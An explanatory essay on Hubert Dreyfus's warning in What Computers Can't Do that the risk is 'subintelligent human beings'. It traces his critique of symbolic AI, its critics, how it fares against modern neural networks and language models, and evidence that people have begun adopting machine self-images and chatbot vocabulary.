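# Hubert Dreyfus's warning about "subintelligent human beings"

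## What did Dreyfus write, and where in the book?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught for most of his career at the University of California, Berkeley, and became one of the best-known critics of artificial intelligence. In his main book on the subject, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that digital computers, as researchers then programmed them, would not reach human intelligence. On page 192, at the end of the ninth chapter, he moved from discussing the machines to discussing the people around them.

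"Our risk", he wrote, "is not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings."

Dreyfus was thinking of machines from a particular kind of research, and the sentence depends heavily on what he had already said about them. He did have in mind worries about AI systems far more capable than people, but out of context the sentence reads like a retort to anyone with such worries.

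### The AI that Dreyfus was writing about

The dominant approach to AI in the 1950s and 1960s was symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols handled by formal rules. A machine can apply these rules without judgement in any situation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed much of the founding idea at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. According to a history that Hubert Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, Newell and Simon had concluded by 1955 that the strings of bits inside a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world. If a string can stand for a chess piece, a program that manipulates strings can serve as rules for reasoning about chess.

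Newell and Simon began their General Problem Solver in 1957. They explained how it worked with the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. He needs to cover the distance to the school, and a car would let him do that. The car won't start without a new battery, so he telephones a repair shop to ask for one. Similarly, the program compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If something prevented that operation, the program treated the obstacle as a new problem. With this method, it solved the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river.

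In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. When Dreyfus published his book, the ten years had long passed and the forecasts had become bolder. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted computer scientists who expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to fifteen years, and one at "genius level" a few months after that. Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at MIT, had written in 1968 that people might soon set machines to improving their own ability to solve problems. He thought this could lead to a "spiral of acceleration" that would be hard to restrain. Dreyfus quotes all of this in his introduction and remarks drily that "it may soon be difficult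 to control our robots". When he wrote of super-intelligent computers on page 192, he was referring to machines that prominent people in the field were promising.

Dreyfus came to the subject from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how people experience the world, and in particular from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. For example, the psychologist Ulric Neisser had described a page as, physically, an array of small mounds of ink on paper. Dreyfus replies in the book that nobody perceives a page that way, and that we normally see a printed page, something with a use. People meet objects inside what he calls a situation, a context of purposes and concerns in which facts already have relevance. He did not believe that programmers could rebuild such a context out of isolated facts and formal rules.

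### From the RAND paper to the book

Dreyfus first set out the case at length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of about ninety pages that grew out of an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. RAND published it in December 1965 with a notice that the views were the author's and not the institution's. The paper's chief targets were Newell and Simon, whose own work had started at RAND.

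Much of the paper is a harsh progress report. In every area he examined, Dreyfus found early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. Newell and Simon had announced a chess program with their colleague J. C. Shaw, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years since the first mechanical dictionary. A reviewer had credited a geometry program with a proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around the year 300. He attributed the difficulties to digital programs' lack of abilities that people rely on, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the inessential. He compared the researchers to alchemists who, having distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, spent centuries trying to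 turn lead into gold.

The paper made him enemies. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He opened it by saying that Dreyfus had revived an "old game of generating curious arguments", and he headed one chapter "Liars?" When the book appeared in January 1972, it had a preface by Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had built one of those early mechanical dictionaries. Oettinger recalled that the targets of the earlier criticism had "simply shouted loud", and asked them to do better this time.

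The book reuses much of the 1965 paper, including the epigraph from Pascal, Simon's predictions, the table sorting intelligent activities by how far a computer could reproduce them, and the passage on the alchemists. The warning about subintelligent human beings seems to be new. It does not appear in the paper's summary, introduction or passage on the alchemists, and no heading in the table of contents concerns what computers might do to people. The paper has a short section on human needs, later the topic of the book's chapter 9, but there Dreyfus uses the vagueness of our needs only to show what a program cannot handle. The 1972 book is the first known appearance of the warning, though Dreyfus published at least one further article on AI in 1967, so an earlier version may exist.

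### The paragraph on page 192

In Chapter 9, "The Situation as a Function of Human Needs", Dreyfus argues that a person who feels a need does not at first know what would satisfy it, and finds out only when something does. His example is a man who falls in love. The man did not need this particular woman before the relationship began, but he becomes someone who does, and he then looks back on himself as having lacked her all along. Dreyfus extends the argument to scientific revolutions, as the historian Thomas Kuhn described them, and then to whole cultures. He says that Greek philosophy introduced a new view of what a human being is, and that Christianity made possible a kind of love the Greeks had not known and made heroism suspect as a sign of pride. He concludes that if culture can change people this deeply, there is "no fixed nature of man".

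The warning comes in the next paragraph. Dreyfus first applies that conclusion to the present, saying that human nature is so malleable that it may be about to change again. He then considers what would happen if the computer paradigm, the habit of understanding human beings on the model of digital computers, became so strong that people began to think of themselves as digital devices. He argues that machines cannot be like human beings, "for the reasons we have been rehearsing", so any growing resemblance would have to come from changes in human beings, who "may become progressively like machines".

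Dreyfus thinks the preparation has been going on for two thousand years. The importance of objectivity, the belief that fixed values govern what people do, the notion that skills can be formalized, and the hope of a theory of practical activity in general have slowly gained influence over that time, reaching psychology and social science. He writes that people have already begun to think of themselves as objects that would fit into the calculations of machines without bodies. The sentence about our risk ends the paragraph and the chapter.

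The warning is more cautious in context than it sounds alone. "Advent" applies to both halves of the sentence, so Dreyfus is describing a kind of person who might arrive, not judging the intelligence of his contemporaries. He qualifies the preceding prediction with an "if" and a "may". His only claim about the present is that people have begun to think of themselves in a certain way, which is much weaker than saying that they have become stupid. He does not define "subintelligent", but the paragraph suggests he means a person who has lost flexible judgement by modelling himself on a rule-following machine. Such a person might still do well on an intelligence test.

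In the first half of the sentence, Dreyfus denies that super-intelligent computers are a risk. His only support for this here is a reference to the reasons he has already given in the preceding 190 pages. A reader who rejects those arguments has no reason to accept the denial, though the worry about people might still be justified.

### How the book actually ends

The text continues for another 25 pages, starting with a two-page conclusion to Part III, the part of the book in which Dreyfus sets out his own view of human intelligence. The conclusion begins by returning to machines. Dreyfus says that AI must start from facts that people have already picked out as facts, and that these become an unmanageable heap once a programmer strips them of their context. In the last sentence he returns to the malleability of human nature, which two pages earlier he had said exposes people to the computer's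 influence. This time he presents it favorably. Because our needs are never completely settled, he says, individuals and cultures can remake what they are, and a machine that moves from one determinate state to the next cannot reproduce this.

In the final chapter, "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus sorts intelligent activities into four areas, from rote association to open-ended daily life, and says where he expects progress. He recommends that people and computers work together, each doing what it does best. In the longer run, he allows that machines of an entirely different, nondigital kind might share something of the human situation. He then returns to the alchemists, who never made gold from lead but left behind ovens, retorts and crucibles. AI workers had similarly produced debugging programs and, at MIT, "a very elegant mechanical arm".

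In the book's last paragraph, on page 217, Dreyfus imagines the alchemist looking up from his retorts and pentagrams to search for the deeper structure of the problem. He points out that three hundred years after the alchemists, people did get gold from lead, but only once they had stopped working at the alchemical level and come to understand chemistry and then the nucleus.

This passage advises the scientists, and whoever is deciding whether to "invest more time and money" in their programs, that they are digging in the wrong place. It is mildly hopeful, since the gold did turn up. The sentence on page 192 is instead about what may become of people who accept the researchers' picture of the mind, which could happen whether or not the research ever succeeds. A reader who took that sentence for the book's conclusion would think Dreyfus had written mainly a lament about modern humanity, but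 most of the book, including its ending, is a technical and philosophical argument about computer programs.

### The later editions

Dreyfus revised the book in 1979, and MIT Press republished it with another introduction as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). In the 1992 edition, the sentence is on page 280 and is again the last of chapter 9. The only change is that "superintelligent" is no longer hyphenated. The closing paragraph about the alchemist is on page 305, with its wording unchanged. Page 192 is therefore correct for the 1972 Harper & Row edition but not for the MIT Press edition.

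The sentence just before the warning did change. In 1972 Dreyfus complained that computers require us to analyse the human form of life as a list of meaningless facts, "rather than the flexible prerational basis of rationality". In the 1992 edition the contrast is with "a field of concern organized by sensory-motor skills". The new wording makes it clearer that people stand to lose their practical concerns and the bodily skills through which they deal with things. The change probably dates from 1979. In his introduction to that year's edition, which the 1992 volume reprints, Dreyfus explains that he has left the original alone except where a sentence or paragraph had proved "murky or misleading", a description that plausibly fits "prerational basis of rationality". He also insists there that common sense is largely know-how, which fits the new emphasis on skills.

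By 1992, Dreyfus's estimate of the opposition had changed far more. His new introduction presents the book as "a view of a bygone period of history". He thought symbolic AI had reached a dead end, as everyone but "a few diehards" could see. Many researchers were moving to neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. In 1972 he had warned against people coming to see themselves "on the model of work in artificial intelligence". He let that warning stand in 1992, though he now believed the work had failed.

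## Why did Dreyfus think digital computers could not match human intelligence?

Dreyfus devoted most of the book to the reasons he said he had been "rehearsing." He started by asking why researchers were still confident that human-level machines were coming when, by his account, their programs had stalled. He traced this confidence to four assumptions, each of which he thought people in the field treated as an axiom when it was only a doubtful hypothesis.

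### The four assumptions

The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with neurons acting as on/off switches. A neuron does either fire or not fire, but Dreyfus argues that this alone does not make the brain digital. If the rate of firing carries the information, the brain works more like a slide rule, which represents numbers by continuous lengths. He thought the neuroscience of the 1960s already suggested this.

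The psychological assumption is that the mind processes bits of information according to formal rules, however the brain itself works. People are not aware of following such rules when they recognize a melody, so defenders of the assumption had to say that the rules were unconscious. Dreyfus considered this reasoning circular, because only a working program could justify the assumption, but the assumption was the researchers' reason for expecting such a program.

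The epistemological assumption is weaker. It holds that even if people follow no rules, a theorist could describe what they do in rules, and a computer could use that description to do the same. Planets move according to equations without solving them, and a cyclist stays upright by steering along curves whose curvature varies inversely with the square of the speed, without needing to know this. Dreyfus accepts such descriptions but denies that every skill has one that a machine could act on. Linguists could state rules for which sentences are grammatical, for example, but not for what a speaker means on a particular occasion. The sentence "The idea is in the pen" is odd, but people who have been discussing promising authors understand it at once.

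The ontological assumption, which Dreyfus considered the deepest, is that everything relevant to intelligence consists of independent facts. A digital computer has to receive its data in separate, definite pieces. Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and a million for "a very great intelligence". Dreyfus doubted that knowledge comes in such pieces. John McCarthy, who directed AI research at Stanford, had treated "being at home" as a physical state. But a man can be at home in his backyard, and he isn't yet at home in a house he has bought but not moved into.

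### Two regresses and a knife

Dreyfus's main argument against the last two assumptions is that they lead to infinite regresses. He takes the first, a regress of rules, from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a speaker needs a rule to use a word, and a second rule to know how to apply the first, then the second rule needs a third, and so on. Programmers can stop this regress by having the machine respond directly to inputs that need no interpretation, such as holes in a punched card or the points of a television image. Dreyfus grants that this works, but he argues that the machine must then get from the points to meaningful objects, which leads to a regress of contexts.

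Dreyfus gives the example of a program that has to interpret a remark about a knife. The knife might be cutlery, a surgical instrument or a weapon, so the program must determine whether the context is domestic, medical or combative. If the context is domestic, the program can infer that the knife probably has to do with eating and interpret what follows accordingly. But it can identify the context only from features of the scene, and these are endless, including the number of people present, the temperature and the day of the week. Which features matter, and what they indicate, depends on a broader context. A mask and gown suggest surgery in a hospital but not at a costume party. The program must recognize this broader context from features too, which requires a still broader context.

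The regress would stop if some features meant the same thing in every context, as a red spot does to a mating stickleback, but Dreyfus finds no such features in adult human life. It would also stop at a context that included all the others. That context would have to be human life as a whole, and nobody can list the features by which to recognize it. A programmer could instead write out a hierarchy of contexts by hand, which works for restricted problems. Any fact may become important in some situation, though, so the programmer would have to spell out everything that people take for granted.

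### Why people escape the regress

Dreyfus thinks people never face this problem, because they never begin with bare facts. His example, developed with help from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is a bet on a horse race. A bettor reads in the obituary column that a jockey's mother has died. He knows that this jockey takes things hard, so he bets against what past results suggest. A program might well store the fact that bereaved people often do less than their best, but nobody would have filed it under horse racing, since it applies to countless other activities. If the program instead retrieves everything it has on jockeys, men and horses, the results will include facts about centaurs, and it must then check each fact for relevance.

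The bettor wants to pick a winner and knows what it is to strain for something and fail, so a threat to the jockey's effort stands out to him. According to Taylor, having a purpose already means seeing the situation in a certain way. People also carry expectations from one moment to the next, so they do not have to keep working out what kind of situation they are in.

Dreyfus argued that human perception starts from an expectation about the whole and fills in the details, while a computer has to build the whole out of details. The body supplies much of this expectation. For example, someone who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither for a moment. Dreyfus also thought a person's needs shape his situation by constantly affecting what he notices. A programmer could give a machine a prioritized list of objectives, but the machine would have to consult it at set points.

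Dreyfus partly admits a gap in this account. Babies start with fixed responses to things such as smiles and nipples and grow into adults who respond flexibly, a transition he calls "obscure". If the regress shows that no machine could get from fixed responses to a grasp of situations, it seems to show the same about children, who plainly manage it.

### What he ruled out

Dreyfus's claim was narrower than his title. He wrote that the human way of being in a situation was unprogrammable in principle "using presently conceivable techniques". He was criticizing attempts to program a finished adult intelligence. He left open whether a "child computer" could start with simple responses and learn, though he suspected that learning required human needs and a grasp of the whole context. In a note, he mentioned one student's program that modeled how an infant learns to suck its thumb, and wrote that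 if this became a trend, it would mean "a complete shift in the goal and methods" of the field. He also allowed for embodied machines that were not digital.

Within these limits he made fairly specific forecasts. His table of the four areas of activity names the kind of program that suits each.

| Area | Some of Dreyfus's examples | Suitable programs |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Word-by-word translation; responses to rigid patterns | Decision tree, list search, template |
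| II. Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe; theorems with a mechanical proof procedure; reading typed pages | Algorithm |
| III. Complex formal | Chess and go; theorems with no mechanical proof procedure | Heuristics that prune a search |
| IV. Nonformal | Riddles; translating natural language; recognizing varied and distorted patterns | None |

Dreyfus expected progress in area II. He thought programs would soon run into trouble in area III, because the possibilities multiply too fast to check one by one, and people narrow them down using abilities that belong to area IV.

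### The table in late 2026

Computers now play chess and go far better than any person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by examining enormous numbers of positions. This method went much further than Dreyfus expected, but go has too many possibilities for it to work alone. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks that picked out promising moves. Dreyfus had said that progress required something like "the master's way of seeing the board as having promising and threatening areas". He could not see how a digital machine would get this, but AlphaGo's networks did that job on digital hardware.

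In mathematics, the best recent success Dreyfus could report was a program that helped solve an open problem in lattice theory. A mathematician chose its starting formulas and deleted distracting ones as it ran. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. The permanent is calculated like a determinant, but without the minus signs. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Such checking belongs in Dreyfus's area II, but finding the proofs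 is clearly an area III task.

The results in area IV count more heavily against Dreyfus, because he expected no program to work there at all. He relied on an example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it in the pen. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, and Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could work that out. Current language models do so easily. That success alone proves little, because their training text probably includes this famous sentence, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind, and people use them for everyday translation.

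Computers' record with distorted patterns is more mixed. Websites used to make visitors type out warped letters to prove they were human, until programs learned to read them. But vision is still a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in general. Still, the pattern fits Dreyfus's observation that computers did better at logic than at the abilities people share with animals, though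 it does not fit the word "None" in his table.

### His later view of neural networks

Dreyfus had made an exception for neural networks as early as 1972. He wrote that the brain might be a large array of randomly connected neurons and that a computer could simulate such an array, but that the program would be "in no sense a heuristic program". Even if the brain did work that way, it would not support Simon's or Minsky's approach.

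He and his brother later sided with Frank Rosenblatt, the early champion of neural networks, who in the 1950s had trained devices called perceptrons to sort patterns. As the brothers recount in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Minsky and Papert published a mathematical attack on the perceptron in 1969. Their proofs covered only single-layer networks, but they added an "intuitive judgment" that larger ones would be sterile too, and funding dried up. The brothers blamed this partly on a philosophical prejudice for breaking things into elements. But they also thought that both approaches had "deep, unrecognized problems" and that neither had been shown to cope with real-world complexity.

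In his introduction to the 1992 edition, Dreyfus wrote that a network has to extend what it has learned to new cases and can do so in many ways. He suspected that it might require something like human needs and a human body to generalize as people do.

Some of his own later arguments nevertheless suggest why networks might succeed. In the lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) said that beginners follow rules, while experts recognize what to do from the many cases they have seen. On this view, an expert who states rules for a programmer falls back to a beginner's level, and the program will perform like a beginner. Deep Blue is an awkward exception, since it had beaten Kasparov eight months earlier with the help of hand-written chess knowledge. Dreyfus also said that children learn about water by playing with it, and end up with about ten thousand examples and no theory. This resembles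 how engineers train a network, although the child learns through physical contact with the water.

Late in life Dreyfus took up another of Bar-Hillel's ideas, the "first-step fallacy". This is the mistake of assuming that a limited early success is the first step on a path to the goal. Someone who climbs a hill should not conclude that he will reach the sky by climbing further. In 2012 Dreyfus still saw no reason to think the field was making progress toward real AI.

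The warning is sound, and Simon clearly committed the fallacy when he based his forecasts on a few puzzles and a logic program. But the warning shows only that early success is weak evidence, not that the goal is out of reach. Dreyfus also relied heavily on early failure, which is weak evidence too.

### Papert and Williams

Papert had already made that complaint in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which answers the articles that came before the book. He objects that Dreyfus takes the failure of one method as proof that no method will work. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, as though it could only check the items one by one. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. This second objection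 looks very strong today, since modern networks depend on enormous amounts of computation, but Papert did not apply it to the perceptron.

Papert also rejected arguments from introspection. A person looking at a clear blue sky sees no trace of the separate cells in the retina, so how thinking feels is a poor guide to how it works, and an even worse guide to how a machine must work. He also enjoyed reporting that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus. Dreyfus replied in a note to his book that he had never said computers would not play amateur chess, only that none could in 1965. In the acknowledgments, he thanked Papert among the people without whom the book would have been "easier to dismiss".

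Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, criticized Dreyfus's philosophical argument when he reviewed the book in *The New York Review of Books* in November 1973. Dreyfus had said that machines cannot tell the essential from the inessential. Williams pointed out that solving a complex problem largely consists of making that distinction, so Dreyfus had restated the failure without explaining it. Williams conceded that the regress stops at certain facts about human life, but he saw no reason why those facts should be inexplicable, or why a programmer could not give a machine "some weak but adequate version of them". He also asked why a machine could not have the intelligence of a simpler animal, or a fragment of human intelligence.

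Williams thought that Dreyfus had conceded too much by allowing for artificial organisms. He argued that engineers who could build one would understand how its structure produced its behavior, and could then model that structure on a digital computer. Dreyfus had tried to answer this argument in the book. He agreed that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system by solving its equations, but said that AI researchers were not attempting this. He added that the calculation might be physically impossible, citing an estimate that no system can process more than about 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second per gram of its mass. That limit seems too high to rule out simulating a brain.

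In letters that *The New York Review of Books* printed in June 1974, Dreyfus protested that he had never offered a proof that computers could not match human intelligence. He had described a pattern in which programs succeeded when only a few specifiable things were relevant and failed otherwise. A program at MIT could discuss a tabletop world of blocks, but another project had failed to get a computer to understand a children's story, because even a simple story involves owning, giving and wanting. Dreyfus argued that fragments of intelligence were no use, since these notions connect with everything else in human life. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in his support that the brain might not consist of separable working parts, in which case a digital model might be impossible even in principle. Williams apologized for overlooking Dreyfus's statement that he had no proof, but maintained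 that most of the arguments were not of a kind that could show anything relevant.

Williams was right that a digital machine could have an adequate version of what people take for granted, but he was wrong, or at least premature, in expecting engineers to understand the structure first and then model it. Instead, they trained networks on huge collections of text, and they still only partly understand the results.

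### Refuted or borne out?

Today's AI systems run on digital computers and do things that Dreyfus said no program could do. They also learn from examples, which is how he said people acquire skill. One can therefore read them as evidence against his view or for it. *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, an article in *AI & Society*, leans toward the second reading and interprets his pessimism as being about the conventional methods of his day.

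Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. Nobody produced a general command of language by listing facts and rules, and the field changed its methods much as he had imagined in his note on the thumb-sucking program. His point holds even though neural networks also follow formal rules, because those rules are for multiplying and adding numbers, not for dealing with knives or kitchens. Dreyfus himself said the problem was the need for explicit rules at the level of meaning, not the binary arithmetic underneath.

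Dreyfus's argument about the regress of contexts has held up less well. It depends on the assumption that a digital machine must identify the context before it can interpret what is in it. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which turns each word into a list of numbers, then revises each list using the others, repeating this through many layers. In a sentence about a surgeon and a knife, each word helps to settle the meaning of the other, and no separate step identifies the context as medical. Dreyfus had noticed that people interpret words and situation together, but he thought a computer would be stuck because it had to break the process into separate operations. Transformers work even though they break it into billions of separate operations.

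A defender of Dreyfus could say that these systems only imitate understanding, using what they learned from the writing of people with bodies and needs. That may be true, and it would explain why vision lags behind text. But Dreyfus was arguing about what machines could do, not what they experience, and he accepted Turing's conversational test as a suitable goal for the field. By that standard, his argument counts against symbolic AI but not against digital computers as such, and he needed it to count against both to dismiss super-intelligent computers on page 192.

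## How could people become "subintelligent", and have they?

Dreyfus based his worry about people largely on a separate argument, so it could be right even if his argument about machines is wrong. In the eight pages before the warning, he tries to show that human beings have changed deeply before and could do so again.

### Needs, leaps and revolutions

Dreyfus begins chapter 9 with an obvious reply to his own objections, that a programmer could add a ranked list of goals to the facts. He answers that no such list could stand in for human needs, which become definite only when something satisfies them, as a man discovers when he falls in love. Dreyfus calls this "creative discovery", a term he takes from the philosopher Samuel Todes.

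Dreyfus then finds the same pattern on larger scales. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard described how such an experience redefines a person. When someone's concerns change, everything around him takes on a new significance. Kierkegaard called the change a leap because nobody could have predicted it from the person's earlier concerns. In science, Kuhn found that researchers share what he called a paradigm, a concrete example of good work that guides them without a complete set of rules. When they adopt a new one, they no longer agree with their predecessors about what the facts are. The gas that earlier chemists had called dephlogisticated air became oxygen, and Kuhn denied that this was merely a new interpretation of the same data.

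Dreyfus treats the rise of Christianity as the same kind of change in a whole culture. He credits Pascal with the insight that nature and culture have no sharp boundary, since people can override even their instincts. If there is "no fixed nature of man", a new picture of people, such as the one the computer was supplying, might remake them too.

### From self-image to ability

These examples show that people's concerns can change deeply, but not that a new self-description is enough to change them. In each case people did something new, and their understanding of themselves changed with it. The man in love met someone rather than adopting a theory about himself. Christianity came with rituals, communities and a way of life, and Kuhn's scientists learn a paradigm by working with it.

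Dreyfus's own account of skill raises another difficulty for his warning. He held that experts who state their rules for a programmer are usually wrong about how they work, yet still perform expertly. So a person can apparently hold a false, mechanical theory of his own mind without losing his judgement, and Dreyfus thought philosophers had been promoting such a theory since Plato.

Dreyfus suggests a link between self-image and ability a few pages before the warning. When people turn their deepest concerns into objects that they can study and choose among, he writes, those concerns "no longer have a grip on us". For Dreyfus, concerns make relevant facts stand out, as the jockey's bereavement stood out to the bettor. Someone who treated all his concerns this way would therefore notice less of what mattered. This mechanism would explain why Dreyfus expected a loss of intelligence and not just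 a change of vocabulary. But his examples of people who reached this condition are Nietzsche and Sartre, and neither seems subintelligent.

### How rules can hold people back

The Dreyfus brothers later described a more practical way that people could lose judgement, through training and institutions. *Mind over Machine* (1986) sets out five stages by which adults acquire a skill. Their late-1990s essay *From Socrates to Expert Systems* illustrates the stages with driving and chess.

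| Stage | How the learner acts | Driving | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognize | Shifts to second gear at ten miles an hour | Trades pieces whenever the point values favor it |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses aspects learned from examples | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which settles what to ignore | Works out that he is leaving the freeway too fast | Decides to attack the king and accepts losses elsewhere |
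| Proficient | Sees what matters, then works out what to do | Feels that he is going too fast, then decides whether to brake | Recognizes the type of position, then calculates a move |
| Expert | Sees what matters and what to do | Simply slows down | Sees the best move, often within seconds |

Learners can get stuck at the third stage if they retreat into detached rule-following. By then they recognize too many features to weigh them all, and no instructor can list the right plan for every situation. They have to choose for themselves, so a failure feels like their own fault. The brothers think this discomfort makes further progress possible. If learners stay emotionally involved, successes strengthen some responses and failures inhibit others, until a sense of the situation gradually replaces the rules.

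The Dreyfus brothers give the example of a driver who causes a near miss while overtaking in a hurry. He might adopt a stricter rule about when to pass and remain a timid, merely competent driver, or he might take the fright to heart without analysing it and have a better chance of becoming a relaxed expert.

Dreyfus gave better examples in a 1995 interview published in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate* (Shields, Dorn and colleagues, 1996). He cited Patricia Benner, who had applied the model to nursing. Some nurses found their failures too painful to face, so they kept their distance, never got beyond competence and burned out under the number of rules they had to follow. He also described a test in which people watched videos of paramedics giving resuscitation and judged how skilled they were. Competent viewers mistook the competent paramedics for experts because those paramedics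 followed the familiar rules, and only expert viewers recognized the actual experts. He gave no figures, but if the result holds, an organization run by people who are only competent will tend to promote the wrong candidates.

In the brothers' own experiment, Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players don't need much conscious calculation. But the experiment involved only one player, who was already better than his opponent, and it didn't test whether training by rules keeps people from becoming experts.

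In the first three stages, people reason by breaking a problem into separate elements and combining them by rules, which the brothers call calculative rationality. Experts also think things through when they have time, using what the brothers call deliberative rationality. They look at the situation from other angles and consult people who see it differently, to test an intuition without replacing it.

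They fear that institutions increasingly accept only calculative reasoning. Their main example is a ballistics expert who has examined thousands of bullets and has no doubt which gun fired a particular one. A court won't accept his judgment alone. He has to point to individual marks and connect them to the gun by general principles, which is not his expertise. Courts therefore favor witnesses who are good at constructing such arguments. The essay ends by urging society not to train children to reason calculatively and "thereby become human logic machines".

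That phrase is close to the 1972 warning, but nobody in the courtroom has to think of himself as a computer. The pressure comes from people demanding explicit reasons, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede they do "for good reasons". An expert who is sure but can't explain why may be wrong. The brothers would have juries rely on the expert's record and good judgement, which works only if someone eventually found out which gun had fired the bullets in his earlier cases.

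Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, connects this later work with the original warning. He writes that Dreyfus thought tutoring programs useful for drilling spelling or algebra, but that more ambitious programs treat the student as a follower of rules, and students who rely on them for too long will never become experts. Brey adds that such programs, together with those that imitate experts, encourage the belief that the mind works like a computer, and that in time people may describe themselves as "abstract thinking machines". On this reading, changes in training and in self-image reinforce each other, which partly fills the gap in the 1972 argument.

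Brey also notes that Dreyfus did not address which tasks need an expert at all. A legislature could replace judges' discretion in sentencing with fixed criteria, which a competent program could then apply. Whether this would improve sentencing depends on how well the judges use their discretion.

### Turkle's students

In a footnote, Brey says that people have to some extent already begun to see themselves as computers. He cites Sherry Turkle's *The Second Self* (1984) as evidence. Over six years, Turkle interviewed more than 200 children and more than 200 adults. She also followed three introductory programming classes in 1979–80 and studied twenty students from Harvard and twenty from MIT more closely.

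Some of the people Turkle met described themselves as machines. At a party, a computer-science student grew impatient with an argument about whether machines could think, saying that she was a machine and that she thought. Another student reinterpreted a slip of the tongue that Freud had discussed, in which a chairman opened a session of parliament by declaring it closed. A Freudian would look for mixed feelings, but she explained the slip as a dropped bit, perhaps due to a power surge. Turkle notes that the student had replaced an explanation by meaning with one by mechanism, which is the kind of change Dreyfus feared.

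Turkle's most elaborate case is Mark, an MIT junior who pictured his mind as several hundred stupid processors shouting into a common trough. He thought consciousness only watched what came up, so he had no free will and, strictly, no self. Although he took the idea of being a machine this far, it doesn't seem to have damaged his judgment. He got top grades and ran a game of Dungeons and Dragons, spending at least five hours on preparation for each hour of play. He called this an art, and took care to leave the players room to be themselves. Turkle believes he was more at ease with people inside a structure of rules. But as a child he had already sorted two thousand Lego pieces by color, size and shape, so his temperament may have led him to his theory, rather than the theory shaping his temperament.

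Turkle's interviews also count against Dreyfus's assumption that people would model themselves on rule-following machines. Jordan, a sculptor, refused to call his chess computer intelligent as long as he thought it followed rules. He changed his mind months later, when he heard that it used heuristics, or rules of thumb, which sounded to him like intuition. The students liked to imagine a society of simple programs whose conflicts produced intelligence. Several also kept a place for an "I". Arlene, a computer-science major who was studying acting, assigned her reasoning to a computer and her feelings to an "animal part", which she said made her feel like herself. These people accepted the comparison with a machine only when the machine seemed less rule-bound, or only for part of themselves.

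Brey is right, then, that some people had come to see themselves as computers. Turkle did not estimate how many, and most of the adults and older children she describes were unusually involved with computers. She also did not measure whether anyone's judgement had suffered. In her introduction to the anniversary edition, written in 2004, she remarks that computational metaphors for the mind have become banal. If so, the self-image Dreyfus warned about has spread widely, but the loss of intelligence he expected from it remains a conjecture.

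### Picking up a chatbot's words

Newer studies show people copying machines without necessarily comparing themselves to them. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words typical of ChatGPT in everyday speech. The revised version of their paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, with scripted talk screened out. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before its release in November 2022. In the period 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

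Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but less consistent pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. Fourteen of the 20 AI-associated words they tracked became more common and six became less so, while synonyms of those words showed no overall trend. They left open whether AI was the cause.

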